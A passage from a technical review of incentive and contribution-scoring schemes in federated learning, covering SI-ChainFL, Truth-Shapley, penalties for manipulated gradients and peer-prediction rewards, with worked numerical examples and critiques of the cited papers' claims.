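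The results for average forecast error are similar. SI-ChainFL's error stayed between 0.102 and 0.149 in all six conditions. With half the participants free-riding, it was 0.109, compared with 0.102 for FedEdge and 0.681 for plain averaging. With 90% poisoning, it was 0.107, compared with 0.316 for RAGA, 0.370 for FLTrust and 0.964 for plain averaging. Zhao and colleagues give no unit for these errors, so they can't be converted into passenger numbers.

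Small differences in either measure may be due to chance. SI-ChainFL was more accurate with 90% poisoning than with 50%, even though far fewer participants were honest, so results probably vary by a few points from run to run.

The figures for plain averaging are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues describe the rail figure of 10.64% as accuracy in predicting sudden surges. If that means the share of days classified correctly, a model that never predicted a surge should score much higher. With 90% free-riding, plain averaging scored 1.27% on photographs in ten equally common categories, where guessing would score 10%. There is no obvious way that copied updates could make a model that much worse than guessing.

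Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found much less damage. Their free-riders returned the current shared model, sometimes with added noise. When half the participants did this, training slowed slightly but final accuracy was about the same. Even when 90% did, accuracy ended up similar, although training was far from complete.

The difference may come from what the free-riders send. Returning the current model unchanged only shrinks each training step. Copying an old update pushes the model in a direction that may no longer be useful, and the damage depends on how old the update is. The 43% accuracy of plain averaging when half the participants free-ride therefore applies to only one form of free-riding.

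When all participants were honest, SI-ChainFL learned about as fast as plain averaging but was slightly less accurate on two of the image datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to random noise that participants add to their updates for privacy. However, the noise settings they report would do far more harm. In a model with a million parameters, the noise in one update would be about 8,000 times as large as the update itself, and averaging 70 updates would reduce the ratio only to about 950. The experiments probably used much less noise, which would protect privacy less.

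### Filtering updates and changing behavior

Zhao and colleagues tested the rail model without its two main components, the score and the vote, then with the score alone, then with both.

| Dishonest participants | Neither | Score only | Score and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% free-riding | 65.83% | 84.49% | 93.33% |
| 50% free-riding | 39.03% | 64.95% | 92.52% |
| 90% free-riding | 10.50% | 60.29% | 88.63% |
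| 10% poisoning | 74.95% | 71.93% | 90.89% |
| 50% poisoning | 15.86% | 55.83% | 86.61% |
| 90% poisoning | 2.23% | 54.37% | 89.38% |

The score prevents much of the harm when many participants are dishonest, but with 10% poisoning it slightly reduces accuracy. The vote raises accuracy by a further 9 to 35 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues don't specify how a validator should decide whether to vote yes, so it is hard to tell what produces this gain or whether real validators could reproduce it.

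None of these tests shows that the reward changes behavior. The free-riders followed a script and kept copying old updates even when they lost the model as a result. A real station could respond by training properly, leaving, or faking its updates more convincingly.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much honest training improves a station's chance of getting the model. Let $V$ be the value of the model in each round, $c$ the cost of training, $p$ the chance that an honest update is accepted, and $q$ the chance that a fake one is. Training pays only if

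$$c < (p - q)V$$

If the validators accept 95% of honest updates and 10% of fake ones, a station will train as long as training costs less than 85% of the model's value. For a small station whose honest updates are accepted only 30% of the time, the limit is 20%. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracy of the final model but not these acceptance rates. Testing the incentive would require both the rates and simulated stations that can choose whether to train.

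### Whether the scores measure contribution

Zhao and colleagues prove that malicious participants can shift the average in one round by at most their combined weight multiplied by the maximum size of an update. Weights depend on scores, so the protection is strong only if malicious participants rarely score high. Zhao and colleagues assume this, and also that participants that improve the model more generally score higher.

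Tests of other approximate Shapley scores give reason to doubt such scores. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) divided photographs among five participants and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels, respectively, with random ones. With plain averaging, the participant with 75% random labels got the highest average score, 0.218, compared with 0.203 for the participant with clean labels. The gaps between participants were smaller than the variation between runs, so the scores were almost no help in judging label quality.

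A simpler score, based on how closely each update matched the average, ranked all five correctly. But it could penalize a station with rare surges, whose useful updates may differ from other stations'.

Pejo and colleagues also found that defenses against bad updates could raise an attacker's score. Under one method that filters updates, a participant with false labels scored 0.210, the highest of the five, compared with 0.192 under plain averaging. The filter removed so much of the harm that the score no longer reflected it.

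*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that scores can also change when the coordinator switches between averaging methods that produce equally good models. In *FedRandom*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) reduce this instability by training repeatedly, choosing an averaging method at random in each round, and taking the mean of the resulting scores. Across 324 scenarios, this mean was closer to the true contributions in 85% of cases than a mean over eight fixed methods.

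However, they defined a participant's true contribution as its share of the records, a measure that Zhao and colleagues reject for rare events. Repeated training would also be awkward for SI-ChainFL, which needs a score in every round to decide which participants to include in the average.

### Validators and their test data

SI-ChainFL requires that dishonest validators hold less than a third of the voting power. With ten validators of equal voting power, at most three can be dishonest. The experiments varied the share of dishonest participants, up to 90%, but not the share of dishonest validators.

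The shares of dishonest participants and dishonest validators are separate only if the validators are independent of the participants. If each of the ten validator seats went to a randomly chosen participant, the chance of having at most three dishonest validators would be 17% when half the participants were dishonest, and about 1 in 100,000 when 90% were. Zhao and colleagues propose electing validators by contribution score, but errors in the scores would then also affect who checks the participants. A railway could instead appoint validators from its operator, its regulator and outside auditors.

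Even a permitted minority of dishonest validators could keep a station out. In the earlier voting example, a station with a score of 0.7 would enter with unanimous support, but if three of the ten validators voted against it, its result would fall to 0.49, just below the threshold.

The validators also need trustworthy test data, which Cheng and colleagues rely on too. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that such data may be unavailable or differ from the participants' own data. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the validation set from 500 to 10,000 examples and found little effect on accuracy, but they didn't test a biased set.

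FLTrust, one of the methods compared with SI-ChainFL, has a similar weakness. Its coordinator trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as its own. In *FLTrust* (2020), 100 trusted images of handwritten digits were enough for the method to withstand several attacks. But when 80% of the trusted images showed the same digit, the model's error rate under one attack rose from 5% to 86%.

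If a rail validation set came mostly from large hubs, contribution scores could undervalue data on passenger surges at small stations. Avoiding this would require verified surge records from many kinds of station, including some that might be reluctant to share them. If one example is one station on one day, a validation set of 10,000 examples would be about an eighth the size of the entire rail dataset.

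## Inflating a contribution score and a score that resists it

Noise, shortcuts and poor test data can distort a contribution score. A participant whose pay depends on its score also has a reason to distort it deliberately. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how participants can do this when they train the models used to calculate the scores. It proposes another score, Truth-Shapley, under which honest training is a participant's best strategy if certain assumptions hold.

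### Why participants can change their scores

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on each combination of data. In federated learning, the coordinator does not hold the records, so it has to ask the participants to train these models and cannot see which records they use.

Zheng and colleagues divide each participant's data into blocks, such as one for each region a company serves, score the blocks separately, and add up the scores. This helps the coordinator choose useful blocks for later training, but it also requires a participant to train on only part of its data in many scoring runs. The participant can make such a run look better by using more data than the coordinator asked for, or make it look worse by corrupting its data. Neither changes the final model, which already exists by then.

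Which trick helps depends on how the run enters the score. Zheng and colleagues study linear scores, which are weighted sums of model values:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\, v(S)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the set of blocks $S$, and $\beta_i(S)$ is the weight of that value in participant $i$'s score. The Shapley value is linear, and so is the leave-one-out score, which measures how much value the model loses when one block is missing. A participant raises its score by increasing values with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights.

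For the Shapley value, the weight of a partial set is positive if the participant owns a larger share of the blocks in that set than it owns overall, and negative if it owns a smaller share. A participant therefore raises its score by training well on sets where its own data dominate and badly on sets where other participants' data dominate.

### An example with two utilities

Suppose utility A has one block of summer readings and one of winter readings, and utility B has one block of storm records. The values are accuracy gains in percentage points. In the last column, A uses both its blocks whenever the coordinator asks it to train on only one season without B's data, and spoils its data whenever it trains on one season with B's data.

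| Blocks in the run | Weight in A's score | Honest value | Value after A's manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 1/6 | 9 | 12 |
| Winter | 1/6 | 9 | 12 |
| Summer and winter | 1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| Storms | −1/3 | 9 | 9 |
| Summer and storms | −1/6 | 15 | 6 |
| Winter and storms | −1/6 | 15 | 6 |
| All three | 2/3 | 18 | 18 |

Compared with honest training, the manipulation raises A's score from 11 to 15 and lowers B's from 7 to 3. If the two utilities divide €18,000 in proportion to their scores, A receives €15,000 instead of €11,000 for the same final model.

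### When honesty is the best strategy

Zheng and colleagues work out which linear scores remove the incentive to manipulate. For every scoring run in which a participant trains, the weights have to meet one of two conditions:

- If the run includes only part of the participant's data, it must have zero weight in that participant's score and in the combined score of the others.
- If the run includes all of the participant's data, its weight must be zero or positive in the participant's own score, and zero or negative in the others' combined score.

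The first condition makes it pointless to use more or less data than the coordinator asked for. The second rewards the participant for training as well as it can. The others' scores matter because a participant's payment may depend on how its score compares with theirs. As printed, the theorem also applies the first condition to runs that include none of the participant's data. This isn't necessary, because the participant can't influence those runs, and it would rule out Truth-Shapley itself.

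The result assumes that each participant believes its full, genuine dataset will produce the best model it can help to train. Zheng and colleagues argue that a participant with better data would already have used it in the final model to earn a larger reward. This may not be true of infrastructure operators, because a utility might withhold records of a security breach from a model that its competitors will receive, yet use them in a scoring run where it trains alone and only the coordinator sees the result.

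### How Truth-Shapley works

Truth-Shapley first scores each participant with the ordinary Shapley formula, treating all of a participant's data as a single unit. In the example, A's data are worth 12 alone and add 9 to B's, so A scores 10.5. B's data are worth 9 alone and add 6 to A's, so B scores 7.5. Of A's scoring runs, only the one on both its seasons without B affects these totals. Training badly in that run would lower A's score.

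A coordinator that never scores parts of a participant's data separately can therefore use the ordinary Shapley value and get the same protection.

The second step uses the Shapley formula again to divide a participant's total among its blocks. The value of a set of blocks is now the score the participant would have received for contributing only those blocks. Participant A would have scored 7.5 with either season alone and scores 10.5 with both, so each season receives 5.25.

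Truth-Shapley keeps several properties of the ordinary Shapley value:

- The scores add up to the value of the final model.
- If the value of a model is the sum of two measures, its scores are the sums of the scores under each measure.
- Two participants whose data have the same effect receive the same score, as do two such blocks belonging to one participant.
- A participant whose data add the same amount to every group receives exactly that amount. The same rule applies to blocks within a participant's total.

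Zheng and colleagues prove that no other score has all these properties. Truth-Shapley does not, however, guarantee equal scores for interchangeable blocks with different owners. Suppose there are three interchangeable blocks, and any one has a value of 12, any two have a value of 16 and all three have a value of 18. The ordinary Shapley value gives each block 6. If A owns two of them and B owns one, Truth-Shapley gives A's blocks 5.5 each and B's block 7.

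Truth-Shapley also requires training fewer models. With three participants and three blocks each, the ordinary Shapley value needs 511 models, while Truth-Shapley needs 79, or 7 if the coordinator wants only the participants' totals.

The guarantee covers a participant's total score but not how that score is divided among the participant's blocks. A could train badly whenever the coordinator asked for winter data without summer data, which would shift credit from its winter block to its summer block. If the coordinator selected only blocks that scored above the average of 6, neither of A's blocks would qualify under honest training, since each would score 5.25. The shift could lift the summer block above 6, and A would gain if selected blocks earned money in later training.

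### How much manipulation changed scores and models

Zheng and colleagues tested five scores on seven tasks, including predicting apartment rents, the topics of news articles and bank customers' responses to marketing. In each test, they divided 8,000 training records into 9 to 11 blocks and gave them to three simulated participants, one of which manipulated its training. They used three kinds of federated learning, in which participants share model parameters, predictions or processed versions of their records.

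The table shows averages over all tasks and methods. Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value resemble the Shapley value but weight group sizes differently. The last three columns show how much worse the model became when the coordinator used manipulated scores to select blocks.

| Score | Manipulator's score | Others' combined score | Model decline: top blocks | Model decline: above average | Model decline: above median |
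|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77% | −90% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | −71% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes in scores are reported on a symmetric scale, which normally divides the change by the average of the old and new values. On that scale, a 77% rise means the new score is about 2.25 times the old one.

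Inflated scores harmed the model because they led the coordinator to choose the wrong data. With the Shapley value, performance on Yahoo questions fell by 34% to 39% when the coordinator kept only blocks that scored above the average. On the bank data, performance never fell by more than 2.3%. The choice of blocks mattered little for that task, since models were about 82% to 83% accurate whichever honest score the coordinator used to select blocks.

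Hiding which blocks the other participants were using reduced the average rise in the manipulator's Shapley value from 77% to 52%, but the rise in its leave-one-out score stayed at 97%. The manipulator could still estimate whether a better or worse result would benefit it.

Truth-Shapley's zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because they follow from the design of the test. The manipulator followed a script that changed its data only where the weights gave it an incentive to. Under Truth-Shapley, following that script means using the full dataset in the runs that require it, which is honest training. A stronger test would let participants search for lies that raise their scores, including lies that shift credit between their own blocks.

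The tests with honest participants are more informative because they show what a coordinator loses by using Truth-Shapley when nobody cheats. On average, models trained on blocks selected with Truth-Shapley performed about as well as models trained on blocks selected with the ordinary Shapley value. The largest average gap was 1.4 points, when the coordinator kept blocks that scored above the average. For handwritten digits, however, that rule produced models that were 6 to 14 points less accurate with Truth-Shapley than with the ordinary Shapley value.

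All these tests used horizontal federated learning, in which participants hold the same kinds of information about different cases. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same cases. For example, a grid operator might have a customer's electricity use while a weather service has the local temperatures. Zheng and colleagues say Truth-Shapley also applies to vertical federated learning, but they leave a full study of manipulation there to later work.

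Doing away with scoring runs doesn't prevent score inflation. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a single participant could greatly raise a low score during ordinary training, while the shared model's accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points. They tested the Shapley value and leave-one-out, so it is unclear how Truth-Shapley would perform. Schemes that score participants' ordinary updates, such as the high-speed rail system, may be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

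### Rules that reward the score over the model

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's real benefit, $W$, from the metric that the coordinator uses to make decisions, $M$. It defines metric gaming as a change in one participant's behavior that raises $M$ without raising $W$. Inflating a contribution score after training fits this definition and becomes more harmful if the coordinator then uses the score to choose data.

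How much room participants have for gaming depends on what the coordinator measures, what it tells them, how it rewards them and whom it audits. Kim and colleagues summarize this in a manipulability index, the highest value any participant can reach of

$$\frac{\max(\Delta M, 0)}{\max(\Delta W, 0) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta M$ and $\Delta W$ are the effects of a change in behavior and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a change that raises the metric by 4 and the real benefit by 2 gives about 2. If the real benefit doesn't rise at all, the result is 400. The index is more useful for comparing rules than as a target, because it reaches zero only if nobody can raise the metric, even by improving the model.

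A second measure, the price of gaming, is the share of the real benefit that gaming destroys. If honest participants would produce a benefit of 90 and gaming reduces it to 81, the price of gaming is 10%.

Kim and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private ones, so that participants can't tailor their updates to a known test. They also propose a way to divide a limited audit budget and prove that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. They report that simulations and an experiment with Fashion-MNIST images matched the patterns their theory predicts.

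Penalties can deter gaming, but they may also discourage useful cooperation. In one model, a participant's payoff is $V - \alpha D$, where $V$ is the payoff before penalties, $D$ is the expected rate of detected violations and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each detected violation. If gaming earns a water company 10 more than honest work and adds 0.2 to $D$, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it, the same threshold as for the energy departments that might poison their updates. Suppose two honest companies each gain 3 by calibrating their sensors together, but this makes their updates so similar that auditors sometimes suspect copying, which adds 0.1 to each company's $D$. They will stop cooperating if the penalty exceeds 30.

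No penalty can both deter the gaming and preserve the cooperation in this case. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to stop harmful gaming never exceeds the level at which all useful cooperation ends, but this example meets their assumptions and contradicts that claim. Better audits could solve the problem. For example, if gaming added 0.5 to $D$, a penalty between 20 and 30 would work.

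### Collusion, copied data and hidden costs

Truth-Shapley considers each participant separately, so it does not prevent collusion. Suppose the summer and winter blocks belong to two different utilities. With honest training, each scores 5.5 and B scores 7. If the two utilities agree to train badly whenever either one is paired with B alone, so that each of those runs is worth 6 instead of 15, their scores rise to 7 each and B's drops to 4.

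Each colluding utility loses 1.5 from its own bad training and gains 3 from the other's. It would gain more by breaking the agreement and training honestly, so collusion requires trust or a way to punish defectors. Two subsidiaries of the same energy group might have both.

Kim and colleagues define the price of cooperation as the effect of such an agreement on the real benefit. Despite the name, a positive value means that cooperation increases the benefit. The agreement between the two utilities would have a value of zero if it only changed how they divided a payment, and a negative value if it led the coordinator to choose worse data.

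Copied data can also raise a participant's total. If A enters the same two blocks again under a second name, Truth-Shapley gives the two identities a combined score of 11, compared with 10.5 for A alone, although the copy adds nothing to the model. A would also get 11 by registering its summer and winter blocks under separate names, without copying anything. Inventing a second identity would be hard for a utility that signs contracts, but it might be easier for the owner of many meters or sensors.

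Leave-one-out discourages copying because it gives identical datasets a score of zero, but two honest utilities that happen to have the same data would also score zero. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier work on measures of data value that resist copying, but they don't test Truth-Shapley against copied data.

Truth-Shapley also gives participants no reason to reveal their true costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (2025) shows that the ordinary Shapley value and leave-one-out have the same weakness when data owners' costs are private. It adapts payment rules from auction theory, including VCG, so that owners do best by reporting their costs truthfully. A coordinator that used such a rule would still need to check the data it was buying.

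Finally, a malicious participant may accept a lower score to damage the model. Zheng and colleagues' central assumption excludes participants that poison the final model, and they leave open the case of a participant that wants both to damage the model and inflate its score.

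## Paying participants to send honest updates

Truth-Shapley removes the gain from cheating when a coordinator calculates contribution scores. Participants can also gain by altering the updates they send during ordinary training, because those updates determine whose data the shared model fits best. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proposes payments between participants to discourage this. In the paper's simulations, participants chose how far to manipulate their updates, and the payments reduced the damage to the model. However, an honest utility could also have to pay if its records suddenly changed, for example in an ice storm.

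### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose five utilities train a model with one parameter. Each utility's error is the squared distance between that parameter and the value that best fits its own data. The best value is 10 for a mountain utility and 5 for the other four, so if all five send honest updates, training converges to the average, 6.

In each round, every utility sends a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce its own error. If the mountain utility triples its gradients, it counts three times in the average, and training settles on (3 × 10 + 4 × 5) / 7, or about 7.14.

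| | All honest | Mountain utility exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameter | 6 | 7.14 |
| Mountain utility's error | 16 | 8.2 |
| Error of each other utility | 1 | 4.6 |
| Average error | 4 | 5.3 |

Chen and Wang prove a general version of this result. If one of $N$ participants multiplies its gradients by $a$, its error eventually falls to $\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2$ times its original value. The average error rises by $\left(\frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\right)^2 d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the honest result and the participant's own best value. The participant's gain also grows with $d^2$, so those with the most unusual data have the strongest reason to exaggerate. In ordinary federated averaging, the mountain utility could get the same result by claiming three times as many records as it has.

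*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a single round in which many participants estimate an average and each can scale its report. In equilibrium, participants exaggerate on average, which biases the shared estimate, magnifies random errors in the data and leaves everyone with a less accurate estimate.

### Earlier penalties for unusual updates

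Competitors have another reason to manipulate their updates, since a firm can benefit when its rivals' models get worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) describes how a firm can add random noise to its update and then subtract that noise from the shared result, so that only its rivals suffer. In the paper's model, when the task is to estimate an average, there is no equilibrium with a limited amount of noise, because each firm gains by adding more as long as its rivals use its reports at all.

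Dorner and colleagues propose charging each participant $i$ a penalty of $C\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2$, where $m_i$ is the participant's update, $\bar m$ is the average update and $C$ is the payment rate. The coordinator divides each penalty equally among the other participants. If everyone's data come from the same source, honest participants expect to receive as much as they pay.

For the estimation task, honesty is an equilibrium if $C$ exceeds $1/((N-1)^2-1)$, or 1/15 with five participants. This assumes participants value money and accuracy on a common scale. Participants also do better joining than working alone, unless they care much more about harming rivals than about their own accuracy. For joining to be better with five participants, the weight on their own error must be at least 0.31 times the weight on their rivals' average error.

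A version without money resembles accuracy shaping in that the coordinator adds noise to the result it returns to participants that send suspicious updates. The researchers found an error in their original theorem for this version while using a language model to translate their proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A participant that ignores the shared result is not harmed when the coordinator makes it noisier, so that participant could add unlimited noise to its own updates. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every participant relies on the shared result to some extent.

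Dorner and colleagues tested the monetary penalty on Twitter posts and on FeMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They trained models with different amounts of added noise and calculated that, with a high enough penalty, the most profitable amount was close to zero. When everyone was honest on FeMNIST, 90% of participants paid less than 0.006 in total, measured in the same units as the model's error. Heavy noise from a third of the writers raised that error by 0.042.

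Chakarov and colleagues adapt the penalty to participants that care only about their own accuracy. They replace the distance from the average update with the size of the update:

$$p_i = C\left[\lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\right]$$

A participant with a larger update than the others pays, one with a smaller update receives money, and the payments add up to zero. In tests on FeMNIST, Twitter posts and lines from Shakespeare, one of three participants exaggerated its updates by fixed amounts. A high enough payment rate made this unprofitable, although on the Twitter data exaggerating had brought little gain even without payments. The results include participants' payoffs, but not how payment affected the model's accuracy.

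Both rules can make honest participants pay in every round if their data is unusual. In the five-utility example, once honest training has settled on 6, the mountain utility still sends a gradient of −8 and each of the others sends 2. Under either rule, the mountain utility pays $60C$ per round and the others receive $15C$ each.

### Charging for sudden changes

Chen and Wang's system has no coordinator. In each round, a participant averages its model with those of its neighbors in the network, then takes a step based on its own data. After the round, each pair of neighbors calculates

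$$\Delta_i = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1}\rVert^2$$

for both of them, where $\theta_{i,t}$ is participant $i$'s model in round $t$. This measures how much a participant's latest step differs from the one before. The participant with the larger value pays its neighbor $C_t(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$, where $C_t$ is the payment rate in that round. Both neighbors already have the models they need, so each can check the amount.

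Suppose one parameter of a participant's model goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.7, while its neighbor's goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.5. The participant's steps are 0.2 and 0.5, which differ by 0.3, so its $\Delta$ is 0.3², or 0.09. The neighbor's steps are 0.2 and 0.3, so its $\Delta$ is 0.1², or 0.01. At a rate of 100, the participant pays 100 × (0.09 − 0.01), or 8.

This is better for honest participants with unusual data. As training converges, everyone's steps shrink and the expected payments fall towards zero, so the mountain utility wouldn't have to keep paying.

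However, the rule could miss steady exaggeration. A participant whose parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.5 and then to 2.0 takes large steps but has a $\Delta$ of zero, so its neighbor would pay it 1. In practice, each step uses a different random batch of records, and exaggeration magnifies the differences between batches, which would normally raise $\Delta$. The proof doesn't seem to settle whether steady exaggeration would pay off, because it adds up payments calculated for each round as if the participant had been honest until then.

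### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee covers participants that multiply their gradients by 1 or more, or add noise that averages out to zero. The error must be a convex function of the parameters, so that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. If the payment rate is high enough and the other participants are honest, the amount of manipulation that can benefit a participant shrinks towards zero over time. Chen and Wang prove that every participant's model then converges to the same optimum as in honest training.

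For strongly convex errors, which curve upwards at least as steeply as a simple bowl, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_{i,T} - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{(T+1)^{v}}\right)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the optimum, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $v$, which lies between 1/2 and 2/3, sets how quickly the steps shrink. With $v = 0.55$, the value used in the FeMNIST experiment, training for 100 times as many rounds reduces this bound by a factor of about 13. For other convex errors, the same increase in rounds reduces the bound on the average excess error by a factor of about 8.

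Honesty is only approximately the best strategy. If everyone else is honest, a participant can gain by manipulating its updates, but Chen and Wang prove that its total gain stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, the limit can grow with the number of rounds.

Whoever sets the payment rate has to know how strongly participants' rewards respond to changes in the model, information that a utility may not have or want to reveal. A tighter limit on manipulation requires a higher rate.

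### Training with and without payment

Chen and Wang simulated five participants in a ring, each with two neighbors. Three were honest, and the other two chose how much to exaggerate and how much noise to add so as to maximize their reward from the model minus their payments.

One task was to recognize FeMNIST's 817,851 handwritten characters. The other was to predict the next character in lines from Shakespeare's plays. The researchers spread the data unevenly among participants and trained each model three times under each of three conditions:

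| Condition | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | Baseline | Baseline |
| Manipulation without payment | Higher than baseline | Lower than baseline |
| Manipulation with payment | Lower than without payment | Higher than without payment |

The pattern was the same on both datasets. Chen and Wang present these results as curves and don't state how many percentage points of accuracy the payment saved. A separate test varied exaggeration and noise in fixed steps. Without payment, more of either raised the manipulators' payoff. With a high enough payment rate, their payoff was highest when they sent honest updates.

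The theory doesn't fully cover these experiments. The neural networks' errors aren't convex, and the payment rate grows differently. In the theorem, the rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but on FeMNIST it starts at 100 and would only about double by round 10,000. It is also unclear why noise was profitable, because a participant's reward in the payoff formula depends only on its own final error, so harming others brings no direct benefit.

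The experiments also leave out malicious participants, who Chen and Wang acknowledge could even earn money by sending very small updates. They argue that strategic participants wouldn't do this because it would make their own models worse. That argument doesn't apply to the owner of a roadside sensor who has no use for the model.

### Rewarding agreement with peers

Paying participants by the size of their updates rewards them whether or not they did any useful training. If the coordinator has no correct answers to check against, it can compare participants' reports with one another, an approach economists call peer prediction.

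Witt and colleagues propose such a scheme, knowledge-free correlated agreement (KFCA). It pairs participants at random and gives them many small tasks. For each task that counts towards the reward, a participant receives

$$\mathbb{1}\{\text{reports on the same task match}\} - \mathbb{1}\{\text{reports on two different tasks match}\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The second part removes the reward for agreement that would happen by chance.

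Suppose utilities label readings as "fault" or "normal", and half the readings are faults. If two honest utilities are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the readings they both label.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same reading | Agreement on different readings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
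| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always report "normal" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

In one version of KFCA, participants label a shared public dataset. In the other, each model parameter is a task, and participants report whether their update raises or lowers it. This second version needs no test data, but tripling an update doesn't change any of its signs, so this version would not discourage the exaggeration described above unless the coordinator also averaged only the signs.

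Witt and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the highest expected reward if identical answers occur together more often than by chance and different answers less often. Participants could earn just as much if they all swapped the labels in the same way, but an honest majority rules this out. They also prove that, with two equally common labels and symmetric errors, the scheme works as long as fewer than half the participants are malicious.

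The researchers tested the sign-based version in a factory's circuit-board inspection system, where five participants trained on 672 images to detect missing components. One participant with poor data received a lower reward, and the other four received similar amounts. They also tested the scheme while adapting language models to general, financial, medical and programming tasks. Free-riders earned close to zero, and participants that reversed the signs of their updates earned strongly negative rewards. These behaviors were scripted, so the tests don't show whether the rewards led anyone to train better.

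### Testing submitted data against everyone else's

Peer comparison can also apply to the data themselves. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same source.

1. The coordinator picks a random value, $T$, from the other participants' data.
2. It calculates the share of the others' remaining values that are no larger than $T$.
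3. It uses the participant's submission to predict that share.
4. The participant's loss is the squared difference between the two.

For example, if 60% of the other utilities' load readings are at most 50 megawatts and a participant's data predict 55%, the participant's loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. For text and images, the coordinator first converts each item into a list of numbers, then averages the losses over the list.

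The reward can be access to other participants' data. In Clinton and colleagues' design for federated learning, the coordinator trains a model for each participant on part of the others' data, and the amount depends on the quality of the participant's submission. This resembles accuracy shaping, but sending more data helps only if the data pass the quality test.

If all the data come from the same unknown source and the coordinator knows how likely each possible source is, honest submission is a Nash equilibrium. Submitting more honest data also lowers the expected loss. Participants do at least as well by joining as by working alone.

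A simpler version doesn't require knowledge of the possible sources, but its guarantee is weak. With 1,000 values on each side of the comparison, it guarantees that lying reduces a participant's expected loss by at most 0.0005. But an honest participant's expected loss is only about 0.0003 for continuous data, and loss can't be negative, so lying couldn't reduce it by 0.0005 even without the guarantee. The case for the simpler version therefore depends on its test results.

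In those tests, a simulated participant doubled its dataset by adding sentences or pictures of flowers generated by AI.

| Genuine data | Average loss, honest | Average loss, half invented |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sentences | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 sentences | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 images | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

Three simpler tests, including the original Cramér-von Mises test, also gave invented text and images a higher loss. On simulated yes-or-no data, however, each of them rewarded at least one way of inventing records, while the version with the exact guarantee did not. The participant followed fixed instructions and didn't search for invented data that would pass the test.

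The method also requires participants to submit their data, so it would suit utilities only if they trusted someone to hold their records or could run the comparison without revealing them.

### Honest outliers on a real network

All of these schemes to some degree treat being different from other participants as a sign of dishonesty. Dorner and colleagues warn that honest participants with unusual data may have to pay large amounts or may stay away, even though their data could be crucial to the model. They recommend keeping the payment rate as low as possible and using the scheme only among firms whose data plausibly come from the same source.

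Chen and Wang's rule avoids permanent charges, but it can still charge an honest participant whose data change suddenly. A utility that trains on its first ice storm may take a much larger step than in the previous round. If its parameter went from 1.0 to 1.2 and then, because of the storm, to 1.7, it would pay the same 8 as a participant that exaggerated.

Under KFCA, the mountain utility could earn more by hiding what only it knows. Suppose 45% of the test readings show ordinary faults that every utility recognizes, and another 5% show ice-storm faults that only the mountain utility recognizes and the other utilities label "normal".

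| Mountain utility's report on ice-storm faults | Agreement on the same reading | Agreement on different readings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 95% | 50% | 0.450 |
| "Normal" | 100% | 50.5% | 0.495 |

The utility would earn 10% more by reporting that the storm faults are normal. The conditions for Witt and colleagues' theorem hold here, since every utility is right at least 95% of the time. But the theorem covers only participants that change all their answers of one kind, such as every "fault", not those that change only some of their "fault" answers.

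Rare events also reduce the reward for honest work. If only 1% of readings showed an attack, two honest utilities whose detectors caught 80% of attacks and falsely flagged 1% of normal readings would earn about 0.012 points per reading, compared with 0.18 in the earlier example. The coordinator would have to pay about 15 times as much per point to cover the same training costs.
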